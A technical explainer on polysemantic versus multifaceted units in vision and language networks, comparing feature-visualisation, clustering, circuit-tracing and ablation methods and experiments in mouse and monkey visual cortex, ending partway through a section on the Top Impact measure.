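Nguyen and colleagues took pairs of photographs from different clusters of the same class, blended each pair in varying proportions and started an optimisation from each blend. For the ostrich unit, one photograph showed heads against a blue sky and the other showed birds on a grassy plain. Each resulting image showed one of these scenes, never a mixture. The starting image determined which type of scene appeared, but most of the detail came from the optimisation, which redrew the birds and changed their number even when it started from a single photograph.

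In other cases, the optimisation moved away from the starting image, turning stuffed and cut-open peppers into whole ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the unit may never have learned to use the stuffing, or that whole peppers are so common in the training data that they pull the search away from everything else. Under the first explanation, the stuffed pepper was never a response mode, while under the second it may be one that the method can't produce.

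The ostrich unit also responds strongly to some leopards and lizards. When the search started from an average of images that mostly showed wild dogs, cows and giraffes, it still produced ostriches. If the unit's response to other animals is a separate mode, clustering found it but the synthesised image did not show it.

One hidden unit in the sixth layer responds to turtles and scuba divers, but also to sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. Synthesis produced something like a turtle wearing goggles from every starting image. The unit may detect a round outline that all these pictures contain, or the turtle may be the easiest mode to reach. Nguyen and colleagues applied two methods that highlight the pixels responsible for a response, but neither showed which explanation is correct.

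Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. One is to optimise images for an unrelated unit, starting from the same ten averages, because anything that appears for both units probably comes from the averages. The other is to report each final image's activation beside those of the photographs in its cluster, because a facet image that activates the unit less than its own photographs is missing something important.

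The researcher also sets the number of clusters, so the number of pictures isn't evidence of how many modes the unit has. Nguyen and colleagues call finding the true number an open question.

Using only the top 2% of inputs also limits what the method can find in hidden units. In the earlier example with kinds A, B and C, centred on activations of 10, 6 and 3, the strongest 2% of inputs would be about 5% A, 90% B and 5% C, although B and C are equally common. Most of the ten clusters would probably divide up kind B. A mode that lies entirely below the cutoff would contribute no images.

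### Optimising several images to be different

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described this seeding method in *Feature Visualization* as having had "limited success". They instead optimised several images at once and rewarded them for being different. With a weight λ for the reward, the search maximises

Σ h(xₐ) − λ Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b),

where the first sum covers all the images and the second covers every ordered pair of different images. G is the *Gram matrix* of an image, a table with one entry for each pair of channels in a layer. To calculate an entry, multiply the two channels' activations at each position and add up the products. The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common.

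Suppose a layer has one channel for stripes and one for dots. Moving the stripes from the left of an image to the right leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so the move does not increase the reward. Replacing the stripes with dots reduces the cosine from 1 to 0. The reward therefore favours images that differ in content over images that differ only in where the content appears.

For a unit that responds to curves, this objective produced four differently curved patterns. For another, it produced several types of ball. For a unit that responds to both cat faces and cars, the separate images showed cats, foxes and cars. The method doesn't need photographs or clusters to start from, so it can't miss a mode just because the dataset lacks examples of it.

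The reward for difference can also create differences that have nothing to do with the unit. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that details such as eyes may appear simply because they make the images less alike. The images may also not be divided the way a researcher wants, with footballs in one and tennis balls in another, because nothing in the optimisation favours that division. Methods that start from real photographs can separate such kinds more naturally.

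Weak modes are also at a disadvantage. Suppose four nearly identical images each produce an activation of 10, and replacing one of them with a different kind of input reduces its activation to 3. The replacement lowers total activation by 7 but removes 6 of the 12 ordered pairs of similar images, which adds 6λ to the objective, so it is a net improvement only if λ is above about 1.2. At that setting, an irrelevant background that lowered activation by only 1 or 2 would earn much of the same reward with a smaller loss.

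### Steering the image towards a chosen kind

For the units of CLIP, Goh and colleagues let the researcher choose the kind of image in advance. They collected pictures on a theme, such as faces or buildings, and trained a linear classifier on an early layer of the network to tell them from ordinary photographs. They then maximised

f(g(x)) + w·(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g(x) is the list of early-layer activations, and f calculates the unit's activation from them. w is the list of the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇f gives the effect of each early activation on the unit, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

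A simpler objective would add the classifier's own score, w·g(x). Goh and colleagues didn't use it because it can reward features that don't affect the unit. Suppose the early layer has channels for letter strokes, white paper and spider legs, and the classifier for text has weights of 1, 1 and −1. The unit depends on strokes and legs but not on paper, so its gradient might be (2, 0, 3). With the simpler objective, the search could raise the score as much by filling the image with white paper as by drawing letters. With the gradient included, paper adds nothing to the score because its gradient is 0.

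This filter produced much better images. It also greatly improved the diversity method when Goh and colleagues measured differences between the filtered activations instead of the raw ones.

OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a post on the same work, lists six facets for each unit (text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature) and an unsteered image. These facets suit a unit like CLIP's Spider-Man unit, which responds to spiders, the printed word "spider" and the comic-book character.

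Choosing the theme avoids unnatural differences, but the search can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A unit that responds to food and tools would get six images, none of them for food or tools. And an image of text doesn't prove that the unit has a text mode, because the second term rewards text as long as some text-related channel affects the unit slightly. The fair test is to compare f(g(x)) alone with the activation from the unsteered image.

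Goh and colleagues also selected the images in their overview of CLIP's units, showing whichever of the ordinary and steered visualisations better illustrated each unit. They had trouble getting feature visualisation to work at all on the largest CLIP models, and didn't know why.

### Newer methods

Much of the recent work aims to make each image look more natural. One method, *magnitude-constrained optimization* (MACO), treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). It fixes the strengths at values typical of natural images and optimizes only the positions. This prevents fine-grained noise, but each run still produces only one image.

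*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to maximise the summed activation of all the units that contribute to a decision. This is a sensible way to show what the units have in common, but it is unsuited to separating the modes of a single unit because it combines even more features into one image.

*VITAL* (2025) is closer to a successor of the 2016 method. It shows four MACO images for ResNet-50 units that activate strongly for unrelated concepts, beside separate images for those concepts. For this experiment, the researchers clustered 1,000 image patches with k-means, then optimised each image so that its activations inside the network were distributed similarly to those of 50 real examples.

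The cluster therefore affects every step of the optimisation, not just the first, which should make it harder for a stronger mode to take over. But matching real examples also reproduces whatever accompanies the concept in them. If every patch with a dog also contains grass, adding grass will help the image match. The four cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often MACO images mix concepts or how reliably the new method separates them.

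The design of vision transformers is another obstacle. Every image token can exchange information with the others, whereas convolutional networks begin with small neighbourhoods. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes visualisation in vision transformers as still challenging for that reason. *VITAL* includes images for the output classes of two vision transformers, along with some failures.

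Another possibility is to split the unit first. Each subunit that DUNE creates outputs a single number, so ordinary activation maximization can run on it. The objective would then specify the mode, so neither a starting image nor a reward for difference would be needed to select it.

### Varied exciting inputs in mouse visual cortex

In an animal, researchers can test whether synthesised images activate the neuron. Ding, Tran and colleagues did this for V1 neurons in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,100 natural images while recording calcium signals from thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained a digital twin and used it to synthesise images. On the second day, they showed the mice these images and recorded from the same neurons.

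For each neuron, they first ran activation maximization on the twin, which gave the *most exciting input*. They then searched for 20 *varied exciting inputs*, images that differ as much as possible while each still produces a strong response. The search minimises

L = average of max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_best, 0) − λ × (smallest distance between any two images),

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image i and r_best is the predicted response to the most exciting input. The first term is 0 once an image reaches 85% of the best response, so there is no reward for going higher. The second term pushes the two most similar images apart, with distance measured pixel by pixel. Ding and colleagues repeated the search with many values of λ and kept the largest one for which all 20 images stayed above 85%.

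Using the smallest distance between images instead of the average prevents them from collapsing into a few groups. Suppose the possible images lie along a line of length 1. Twenty images have an average distance of 0.53 if ten are at each end, but only 0.37 if they are evenly spaced, so maximising the average would favour two groups of identical images. The smallest distance is 0 for the two groups and 0.05 for the even spacing, so the actual objective favours even spacing.

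Pixel distances need a reference point, because images can differ considerably even when a neuron has only one preferred pattern. For a linear unit and images of fixed norm, each image can combine 85% of the preferred pattern with 53% of a second pattern at right angles to it, and the second pattern can differ from image to image. Twenty such images can all be 0.76 times the norm away from one another, which is more than half the distance between two unrelated images.

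Ding and colleagues therefore ran the same search on simulated cells whose behaviour they knew. For simple cells, the images had the same stripes in the same position. For complex cells, the stripes had the same orientation and width but different positions, as expected. On a diversity scale from 0 for ideal simple cells to 1 for ideal complex cells, the real neurons formed a continuous range, with the two kinds of simulated cell at opposite ends.

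### Testing the images in the animal

Across 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting input, which is strong but below the predicted 85%. Ding and colleagues chose most of these neurons from those with high diversity, so the result mainly describes neurons that suit the method. A further test on randomly selected neurons gave similar findings.

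An average over 20 images could hide a few that failed completely, so for 149 neurons, Ding and colleagues showed ten of the images 20 times each. Only 18% of these images produced a response significantly below the 85% target. The other 82% may also have missed the target, because 20 noisy measurements can easily fail to detect a modest shortfall. A separate analysis of the test's sensitivity put the typical response to a single image at 64% to 73% of the best one.

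Ding and colleagues tested whether the varied images excited the neurons only because they resembled the most exciting input. They used two sets of control images that were closer to that input, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images. One set was made by changing the most exciting input in random directions, and the other contained natural image patches. In 318 neurons, the randomly changed images produced 55% of the response to the varied images, and the natural patches produced 63%. These neurons therefore tolerate particular changes much better than others of the same size or smaller.

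The results also held up when Ding and colleagues changed the method. They tried starting from random noise instead of noisy copies of the most exciting input, measuring distance by the predicted responses of the whole population, and using a different kind of twin. Each time, the new images for a neuron resembled its original ones more than they resembled images for other neurons. Starting from noise is the most relevant check here, because a search that begins at the most exciting input could easily miss a separate mode elsewhere. However, as in the monkey study, the twins could share some errors.

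### Neurons with two-part receptive fields

In many neurons, the 20 images varied in only one part of the receptive field and had the same pattern in the other. Ding and colleagues call this *bipartite invariance*. The variable part looked like crops from different places in a single texture.

To test this description, they built new images by keeping the fixed part of the most exciting input and filling the variable part with random pieces of an optimised sheet of texture. These images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. When pieces of texture filled the whole receptive field, the response fell to 31%. This is good evidence for the division into fixed and variable parts, because the texture model generates new images and most of them work.

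Ding and colleagues also removed each part from the most exciting input. Neurons kept 74% of their response without the fixed part but only 33% without the variable part. In the composite images, putting random natural patches in the fixed part reduced the response to 55%. The wrong pattern there thus seems to reduce the response more than no pattern does, which would fit a suppressive effect. Filling the variable part with textures optimised for other neurons reduced the response only to 74%, which suggests that much of that part's contribution doesn't depend on the exact texture.

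The variable part usually preferred finer detail than the fixed part. This could help a neuron detect the edge of an object whose texture differs from its background. In tests that presented the twin with striped objects on striped backgrounds, 99% of the V1 neurons responded most to an image containing such an edge, while most simulated simple and complex cells preferred uniform stripes. Ding and colleagues compare these neurons to units in artificial networks that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other.

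The search spreads its images evenly whether the neuron has one broad mode or several narrow ones, so 20 varied images can't be counted as 20 response modes. Images that show different pieces of one texture beside the same fixed pattern are all one kind of input. Finding separate modes would require looking for gaps between the images, and for drops in the response as one image gradually changes into another.

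### What the 85% floor leaves out

The search returns only images whose predicted response is at least 85% of the best, so it excludes weaker modes. In the worked example, the typical response to an input of kind B is 60% of the typical response to A, so B would never appear among the varied images.

The floor is also much stricter than a sample of the top 2%, so this method ignores almost all the images the neurons respond to. When Ding and colleagues ran 41 million natural image patches through the twin, only 0.006%, or about one in 17,000, reached 85% of the best response. Only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such patches.

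Lowering the floor would allow images from weaker modes, but it would also allow arbitrary content. For a linear unit, an image that produces 85% of the best response can devote 28% of its squared contrast to patterns that have no effect on the unit. At 50%, that share rises to 75%, and a search for variety would use it for whatever makes the images most different. Ding and colleagues chose 85% because earlier work on simulated complex cells had found that going lower added little variety. That is a good reason when mapping what a neuron tolerates near its peak, but it doesn't apply to a neuron with a second, weaker mode, where the additional variety would appear only once the floor fell below that mode's response.

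## Deciding whether the modes are one feature or several

Separate clusters and separate synthesised images show that a unit has several response modes, but not whether those modes are one feature or several. Gupta and Kumar, for example, found that their index of polysemanticity was higher in the last block of ResNet-50 than in the block before it. The median channel of the last block scored above three quarters of the channels in the earlier one. They attribute the rise to superposition, which would let deeper layers pack complex concepts into fewer units. But the index measures how clearly a channel's inputs divide into clusters. High-scoring channels in the earlier block tended to respond to textures such as fur and stripes, and those in the last block to objects and parts of objects. Photographs of one kind of object can differ more than photographs of one texture, so a layer with many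 multifaceted units might produce the same rise.

### Three explanations for two modes

When a unit responds strongly to two kinds of photograph that look nothing alike, one explanation is that both kinds show the same concept and the unit has a single function. CaffeNet's grocery-store unit is the clearest example. Training raised its output for every photograph labelled "grocery store", whether it showed shelves or a shopfront, and the network uses that output only as the score for that class.

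Another explanation is that both kinds share a simple property that people overlook. A unit in the middle of a network receives information about contours and textures, but a person looking at its top examples names the dogs and spoons in them. InceptionV1's fur unit would seem polysemantic to anyone who described its inputs by object. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example from physics. Someone who has never heard of entropy might study a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, and conclude that it has two meanings.

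*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measured this kind of mistake in GPT-2. Of the units that detect a particular word, 67% responded largely regardless of the word's meaning, and only 0.1% were selective for one meaning. A unit that detects the word "bank" is active in texts about rivers and in texts about loans, so it seems to have two unrelated topics although it detects a single string of letters. A classifier given only these units' activations could identify the word in 85% of cases but its meaning in only 42%, which is close to chance.

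The remaining explanation is superposition, meaning that the modes are unrelated features that the network stores in one unit because it has more features than units.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer with two units has to represent cats, cars and flowers. If each unit responded to only one feature, the layer could represent only two of the three. At least one unit therefore has to respond to two features, whether or not they resemble each other.

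The features interfere least if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Flower | −1 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds equally to cats and cars, and only unit 2 distinguishes them. To detect a cat, the next layer can multiply each unit's activation by its value in the "cat" row and add the results. A cat gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. A car gives 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and a flower also gives −0.5. A ReLU turns both negative values into 0, so the detector responds only to the cat. If a cat and a car appear together, the detector gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value.

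Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of images, two or more appear together in only about one image in 3,400. A layer that used one unit for cats and the other for cars would avoid this interference but miss every flower, and flowers appear in one image in 100, so superposition is the better choice. If each feature appeared independently in half of all images, at least two would appear together half the time, and the interference would do much more harm.

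*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of the idea, describes two units that represent five concepts. The concepts' directions are then closer together, so a network that receives "dog" and "heart" together might register "apple" instead.

Features that share a unit because of superposition should rarely occur together, and they need not have anything in common. If the unit instead responds to a single overlooked property, both kinds of input would have to have that property.

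Unrelated modes don't prove superposition, however, because features at right angles can also share units, as in the earlier example from Shi and colleagues. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists two further causes: features that the network represents nonlinearly, and computation that doesn't use separate features at all. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that features needn't line up with units. If the next layer multiplies the activations x by a matrix W, we can rotate the activations with a matrix R and replace W with WR⁻¹. The network behaves exactly as before, because WR⁻¹Rx = Wx, but each unit responds to a different mixture of features.

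A nonlinearity breaks this equivalence. Suppose a rotation turns a feature's activations from (0, 1) into (−0.7, 0.7). A ReLU then changes them to (0, 0.7), so rotating back no longer recovers the original. This favors lining features up with units, but doesn't remove polysemantic units altogether.

### The cat-and-car unit in 2020 and 2026

*Zoom In*, the 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, made InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit the standard example of polysemanticity. They rejected the idea that the unit detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the synthesised images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. They also found a clean car detector that fed into many polysemantic units in the next layer. This fits superposition well, since the network already had a separate car feature and then spread it over units with other uses.

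In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay rejecting that interpretation. He now thinks the unit detects V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes his argument that a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle both contain a V, and that the unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes suppress the unit. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common.

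The pool table is the best of these examples, because it is neither an animal nor a vehicle. The bullet train is less convincing, since a detector for the fronts of cars might respond to it anyway. The dobermann is ambiguous because it has a long, narrow muzzle, and someone who didn't know the unit's response could easily have called its face pointed. The V hypothesis also has to explain the unit's response to cat legs.

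To test the "V shape" description, raters who don't know the activations could mark every image that contains a clear V. If they marked 90% of the images that activate the unit strongly and 60% of those that don't, the description would be poor even though it fits nearly all the top examples. Researchers could also show the network a plain V on a grey background. If the V activated the unit nearly as much as a cat does, it would explain most of the response. If it activated the unit only a tenth as much, the unit would probably depend on something more specific to cats and cars.

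Cammarata also describes units whose modes form a chain, a pattern he calls *recursive generalization*. In an example that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, a language-model unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". "Do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", but "diy" connects the two. If "diy" were missing from the sample, the unit would look like an arbitrary mixture.

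Another unit responded to "pr", to Bengali text and to encoded web addresses. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words. Until then, these responses too would have looked like evidence for superposition.

His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large language model, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative end of a unit's range, so a unit with a different mode at each end can count as two poles with one job each. Counting by pole is sensible, but it makes the 90% figure hard to compare with the earlier counts of 31% and 85% polysemantic units.

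Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The loose definition is the audit's main weakness, because "one main job, often with small related offshoots" leaves a lot to the rater's judgment. A technical paper with the details has not yet appeared. Still, the essay shows that people can overlook a plausible common property for years, even in one of the field's best-known units.

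### Looking for a shared local pattern

If an overlooked property explains a unit's modes, images that look different overall should contain the same small pattern. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested this in macaque monkeys. They recorded from V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), a later stage of visual processing. In each session, they chose one recording site and ran two searches for images that activated it:

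1. Two image generators each propose a batch of images. DeePSim makes textures without whole objects, and BigGAN makes realistic pictures of objects.
2. The monkey sees both batches mixed together, with each image on screen for 100 milliseconds.
3. A search algorithm uses the site's average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after each image appears to propose the next batch for each generator.
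4. The cycle repeats, with each generator improving its own images separately.

The search works directly on the animal's responses, so it doesn't need a digital twin. Wang and Ponce ran 170 paired searches and kept 154 after removing short or unstable sessions. In one PIT session, the DeePSim search produced a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search produced a birdlike creature on grass. The site responded about equally to both images, and the creature's neck had a curved edge like the one in the brown surface.

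Responses to the two generators' images were typically comparable only in PIT. When both searches succeeded there, the final images from each generator produced on average 82% of the session's highest response. In V4, textures reached 90% and objects 78%. In V1, none of the ten object searches clearly raised the firing rate.

To find out which part of an image mattered, Wang and Ponce ran the images through AlexNet, an image classifier that represents each image as a 13 by 13 grid of positions. At each position, they measured how well the features predicted the site's responses, which produced a map called an *attribution mask*. The median correlation between the two masks was 0.13 for 84 texture–object pairs from the same site and 0.004 for pairs from different sites.

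This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the similarity is weak. At a correlation of 0.13, one mask explains less than 2% of the variation in the other. Correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.60 for the same site and from −0.43 to 0.52 for different sites, so the two groups overlap almost completely. The masks also show only where the important content is, so a site that responded to two unrelated things in the same part of the image could produce similar masks.

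Comparing the content of the images gives an equally small difference. With ResNet-50 features, the best texture and object images had an average similarity of 0.414 if they came from the same site and 0.397 if they came from different sites. Given the spread of these scores, and assuming they are normally distributed, a same-site pair would be more similar than a different-site pair about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference may be small partly because the comparison uses whole images, so a curve shared by a smear of colour and a bird on a lawn can have little effect on the score.

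Wang and Ponce conclude that their results favour shared local features over superposition, though they allow that superposition may occur at certain moments of the response. In PIT, responses were stronger to textures between 50 and 90 milliseconds after the image appeared, and stronger to objects from 110 milliseconds onwards. A site can therefore have the same average response to two images even if the timing of its responses differs. Many of the recordings also combined signals from several neurons, so two neighbouring neurons that each respond to a different thing would look like a single neuron with two modes.

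The study makes shared local patterns plausible, but the measured similarities are too small to rule out unrelated features at any one site. A more direct test is to show the suspected pattern alone and then remove it from both images, much as Ding and colleagues did with the fixed and variable parts of mouse receptive fields.

### Tracing the routes into a unit

In an artificial network, researchers can also check whether two modes activate a unit through the same lower-level units. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE* (2024), assume that each feature has its own *circuit*, a set of connected units that produces it. For each of the 100 images that activate unit k most, they calculate

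Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂A_k/∂Aᵢ

for every unit i in the layer below. Aᵢ and A_k are the two units' activations, and ∂A_k/∂Aᵢ is the effect of a small change in Aᵢ on A_k. If the layers are separated only by a weighted sum and a ReLU, and unit k is active, this effect is just the connection's weight. Rᵢ is then the same as the contributions in DUNE.

K-means groups the 100 images by their R values, and each group becomes a "virtual" unit. PURE assigns a new image to the virtual unit with the closest group centre. DUNE changes the weights to create its subunits, whereas PURE leaves the original unit in place and sorts its inputs.

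In ResNet-50, PURE separated lipsticks from wild boars in unit 1929. It also divided unit 1506, but the two groups seemed related because both contained white spots, either on dark round objects or on birds' wings. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* lists unit 1506's inputs as clock faces, tall birds and combination locks, and treats the unit as polysemantic. Whether the unit has one meaning or several depends partly on whether the description names objects or a visual pattern.

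Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were within and between groups. PURE's groups were better separated than groups based on the layer's activations. One reason can be seen in unit 1028, which responds to vegetation on the horizon. The layer's activations also changed when a picture contained an aeroplane or a boat, while the R values were less sensitive to such irrelevant content.

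These scores don't show how many polysemantic units the network has, because Dreyer and colleagues fixed the number of groups in advance, usually at two. Similarity as measured by CLIP may also differ from similarity as judged by a person.

Two modes can be related even if they depend on different lower-level units. Shelves probably activate the grocery-store unit through lower-level units for fruit, and shopfronts through units for buildings, but both are facets of one concept. Comparing the lower-level units is more useful for testing whether two modes share an overlooked property, because if they do, the same units should produce most of the response in both modes.

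Suppose the cat-and-car unit receives input from units for V shapes, whiskers and headlights. The V unit has an activation of 2 for both cats and cars, and the whisker and headlight units each have an activation of 1 when their feature is present.

| Weights for V, whiskers, headlights | Contributions for a cat | Contributions for a car | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | (6, 1, 0) | (6, 0, 1) | 0.97 |
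| 0.5, 5, 5 | (1, 5, 0) | (1, 0, 5) | 0.04 |

The pictures in both rows contain the same V, and the top examples could look identical. In the first row, the V accounts for most of the unit's response to both animals and vehicles, so "V shape" is a good description. In the second, the unit responds mainly to whiskers and headlights, and the V contributes little.

This test only works if the lower-level units are easy to interpret. If one of them responds to both whiskers and headlights, the routes can look the same even though they don't detect a common property. Sparse autoencoders may help. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the network's early layers, which split some polysemantic units into clearer features and revealed curve detectors that weren't visible in individual units.

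### Checking whether the same change always helps

A unit that compares every image with one fixed pattern w should always respond to the same kind of small change. If its response is h(x) = f(w·x), the gradient is f′(w·x)w, which always lies along w and never reverses direction if f never decreases. Comparing the gradient across response modes can therefore show whether one pattern explains them all.

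Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues did this for ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain, in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* (2022). Researchers usually classify these cells as ON if they respond to increases in light, OFF if they respond to decreases, and ON-OFF if they respond to both. Goldin and colleagues showed natural images to retinas from mice and axolotls, adding a different faint checkerboard each time an image appeared. For each image, they averaged the checkerboards, giving more weight to those that produced more spikes. The average shows which small change to that image most increases the cell's response.

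In about 14% of mouse cells, brightening the centre of the receptive field increased the response to one image, while darkening it increased the response to another. A model with a single fixed pattern couldn't reproduce this, but a small neural network that combined ON and OFF inputs could.

Goldin and colleagues then used a drug to block the ON pathway. Sensitivity to brightening remained in only 4% of the cases where they had first found it, while sensitivity to darkening hardly changed. The two kinds of sensitivity therefore came through separate pathways.

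Even so, a single feature described much of what these cells did, because their responses reliably encoded contrast. A simplified cell shows how this can happen. Let x be the brightness of a spot relative to grey, and let the cell's response be

h(x) = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) = |x|.

The first term is the ON pathway and the second is the OFF pathway. Brightening the spot increases the response at x = 3, and darkening it increases the response at x = −3. Blocking the ON pathway leaves only the response to dark spots. "Difference from grey" completely describes the cell's response, even though the cell has two pathways and the direction of its sensitivity to brightness reverses.

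A changing gradient thus rules out one fixed pattern, but the unit may still detect a single concept. A constant gradient doesn't prove that there is only one concept, either. A unit that adds up fur and violin strings has the same gradient for dogs and violins when we measure it in the layer below, because the two weights never change. It's better to measure the gradient in the pixels, because the change that most increases the activation will probably affect the fur in a dog image and the strings in a violin image. In a convolutional network, we also need to align the images first, because the gradient moves with the pattern that the unit detects.

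### How the vocabulary changes the answer

The last two tests depend on how the network works, but whether modes count as "related" also depends on which concepts we allow. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this explicit by treating a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. A unit also defines a set, N, of all inputs that activate it. Interpreting the unit means comparing N with the sets people have names for.

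Suppose N consists of 500 cat faces and 500 car fronts. If our vocabulary contains only "cat face" and "car front", the unit covers two concepts and is polysemantic. If we add "V shape" and it applies to the same 1,000 images and no others, one concept is enough. The unit hasn't changed, so on this account whether it is polysemantic depends on human vocabulary.

Taken too far, this would make every unit monosemantic, since we could invent a word for "whatever activates unit 55". A useful concept has to be defined independently of the unit, and it has to exclude the right inputs as well as include them. The F1 score measures both:

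F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the unit's inputs that the concept covers and R is the share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit. If "V shape" covered 95% of the unit's inputs but only 10% of V shapes activated the unit, F1 would be 0.18.

Zhang and colleagues found that samples can be misleading when they studied sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they looked for a unit that responds to tokens beginning with it. In only 5% of cases did the tokens that activated the unit closely match the tokens beginning with the letter. The unit for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and the letter units favoured tokens with their letter in second place. A rule describing the "b" unit scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The description "V shape" could likewise score well on test images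 but poorly more broadly if those images contain too few of the many V-shaped things in the world.

The same framework shows why a continuous range of activating inputs doesn't prove that two modes are related. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of its inputs. If a cat image and a car image both fall on the active side, so does every point on the line between them. For example, if their sums before the ReLU are 6 and 4, the midpoint gives 5. Gradually changing the activations that feed the unit from the cat's to the car's can therefore never reveal a gap, even if the two modes are unrelated. To look for a gap, the change has to be made in the pixels or in an image generator.

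Even a unit that matches no human concept well can be useful in combination with others. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best single autoencoder unit for a fish called the tench had an F1 of 0.45. Requiring five units to be active together raised the F1 to 0.77. None of the five detected only tench, but each excluded some of the wrong images. The experiments cover sparse autoencoders, so they don't show how often a network's ordinary units work this way.

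Other definitions of a feature lead to different verdicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) allows for concepts that have no natural human description, provided they form a coherent unit of information that the network can reuse. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* discusses a tentative definition from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which says a feature is a property that would reliably have its own unit in a large enough network. If a larger classifier had separate units for shopfronts and fruit shelves, they would be separate features under this definition, even though both are facets of a grocery store. It's therefore best to state which definition a verdict uses.

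### The two units compared

| Evidence | Grocery-store unit | Cat-and-car unit |
|---|---|---|
| A single description | "Grocery store", which the training labels fixed in advance | "V shape", which Cammarata proposed after studying the unit |
| Shared local pattern | Hardly any between shelves, cashier and shopfront | Possibly a V-shaped contour; needs blind ratings and plain V shapes |
| Routes into the unit | Probably different for fruit and buildings, which is compatible with one concept | The same V-detecting inputs would favour one property; separate inputs for whiskers and headlights would favour two features |
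| Most effective small change | Probably different for each facet, which is also compatible with one concept | Strengthening the V should help in both cases if it explains the response |
| Use by the network | Score for a single class | Can contribute to several classes, which is compatible with both explanations |
| Verdict | Multifaceted | Polysemantic if described by objects; one visual property if "V shape" passes the tests |

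For the grocery-store unit, the training label matters more than the lack of shared shapes, because the network has to give the same answer for all of the unit's facets. The cat-and-car unit is hidden and has no label, so the routes and the response to a plain V matter most. If the V produces most of the response to both cats and cars, "polysemantic" is the wrong word for the unit. If whiskers produce most of the response to cats and headlights produce most of the response to cars, the 2020 interpretation was right, even though nearly every picture contains a V.

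## Measuring which activation levels affect the output

A unit can have a response mode that doesn't affect the network's output. For example, unit 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds to skiing and, more weakly, to dogs. The next layer multiplies the unit's activation by one weight per class and adds each result to that class's score. Suppose a photograph of a husky gives an activation of 2, and the weight is 0.1 for huskies and for every other class that the network might choose for this picture. The unit then adds 0.2 to all of these scores. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the unit's response to the husky doesn't affect which of these classes the network chooses.

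To find out whether a mode matters, we can restrict ablation to one activation band:

h̃(x) = r if a ≤ h(x) ≤ b, and h̃(x) = h(x) otherwise.

Here a and b are the limits of the band and r is the replacement value, usually 0. Activations outside the band stay the same, so any change in the output comes from activations inside it.

If an image classifier processes each image separately, one ablation run covers every activation band. We ablate the unit on every image, record each change in the output, and then sort the changes by the unit's original activation. In a language model, changing an activation at one token can affect later tokens, so each band needs its own run.

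### The Top Impact measure

Oikarinen and Weng used this approach in the 2024 paper that introduced their linear explanations, which describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one channel at a time, and measured the effect on the ImageNet validation images. The impact of unit k on an image x with the correct label y is

I_k(x, y) = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2.

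ΔAcc is a score for each image, divided by the number of images that the intact network gets right. The score is 1 if the network gets the image right only with the unit, −1 if it gets it right only without the unit, and 0 otherwise. ΔL is the loss with the unit minus the loss without it, divided by the intact network's total loss. The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability, so a positive impact means that the unit helps.

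*Top Impact* is the share of a unit's total effect that comes from the fraction β of images with the highest activations:

TI_k(β) = Σ |I_k| over the top β of images / Σ |I_k| over all images.

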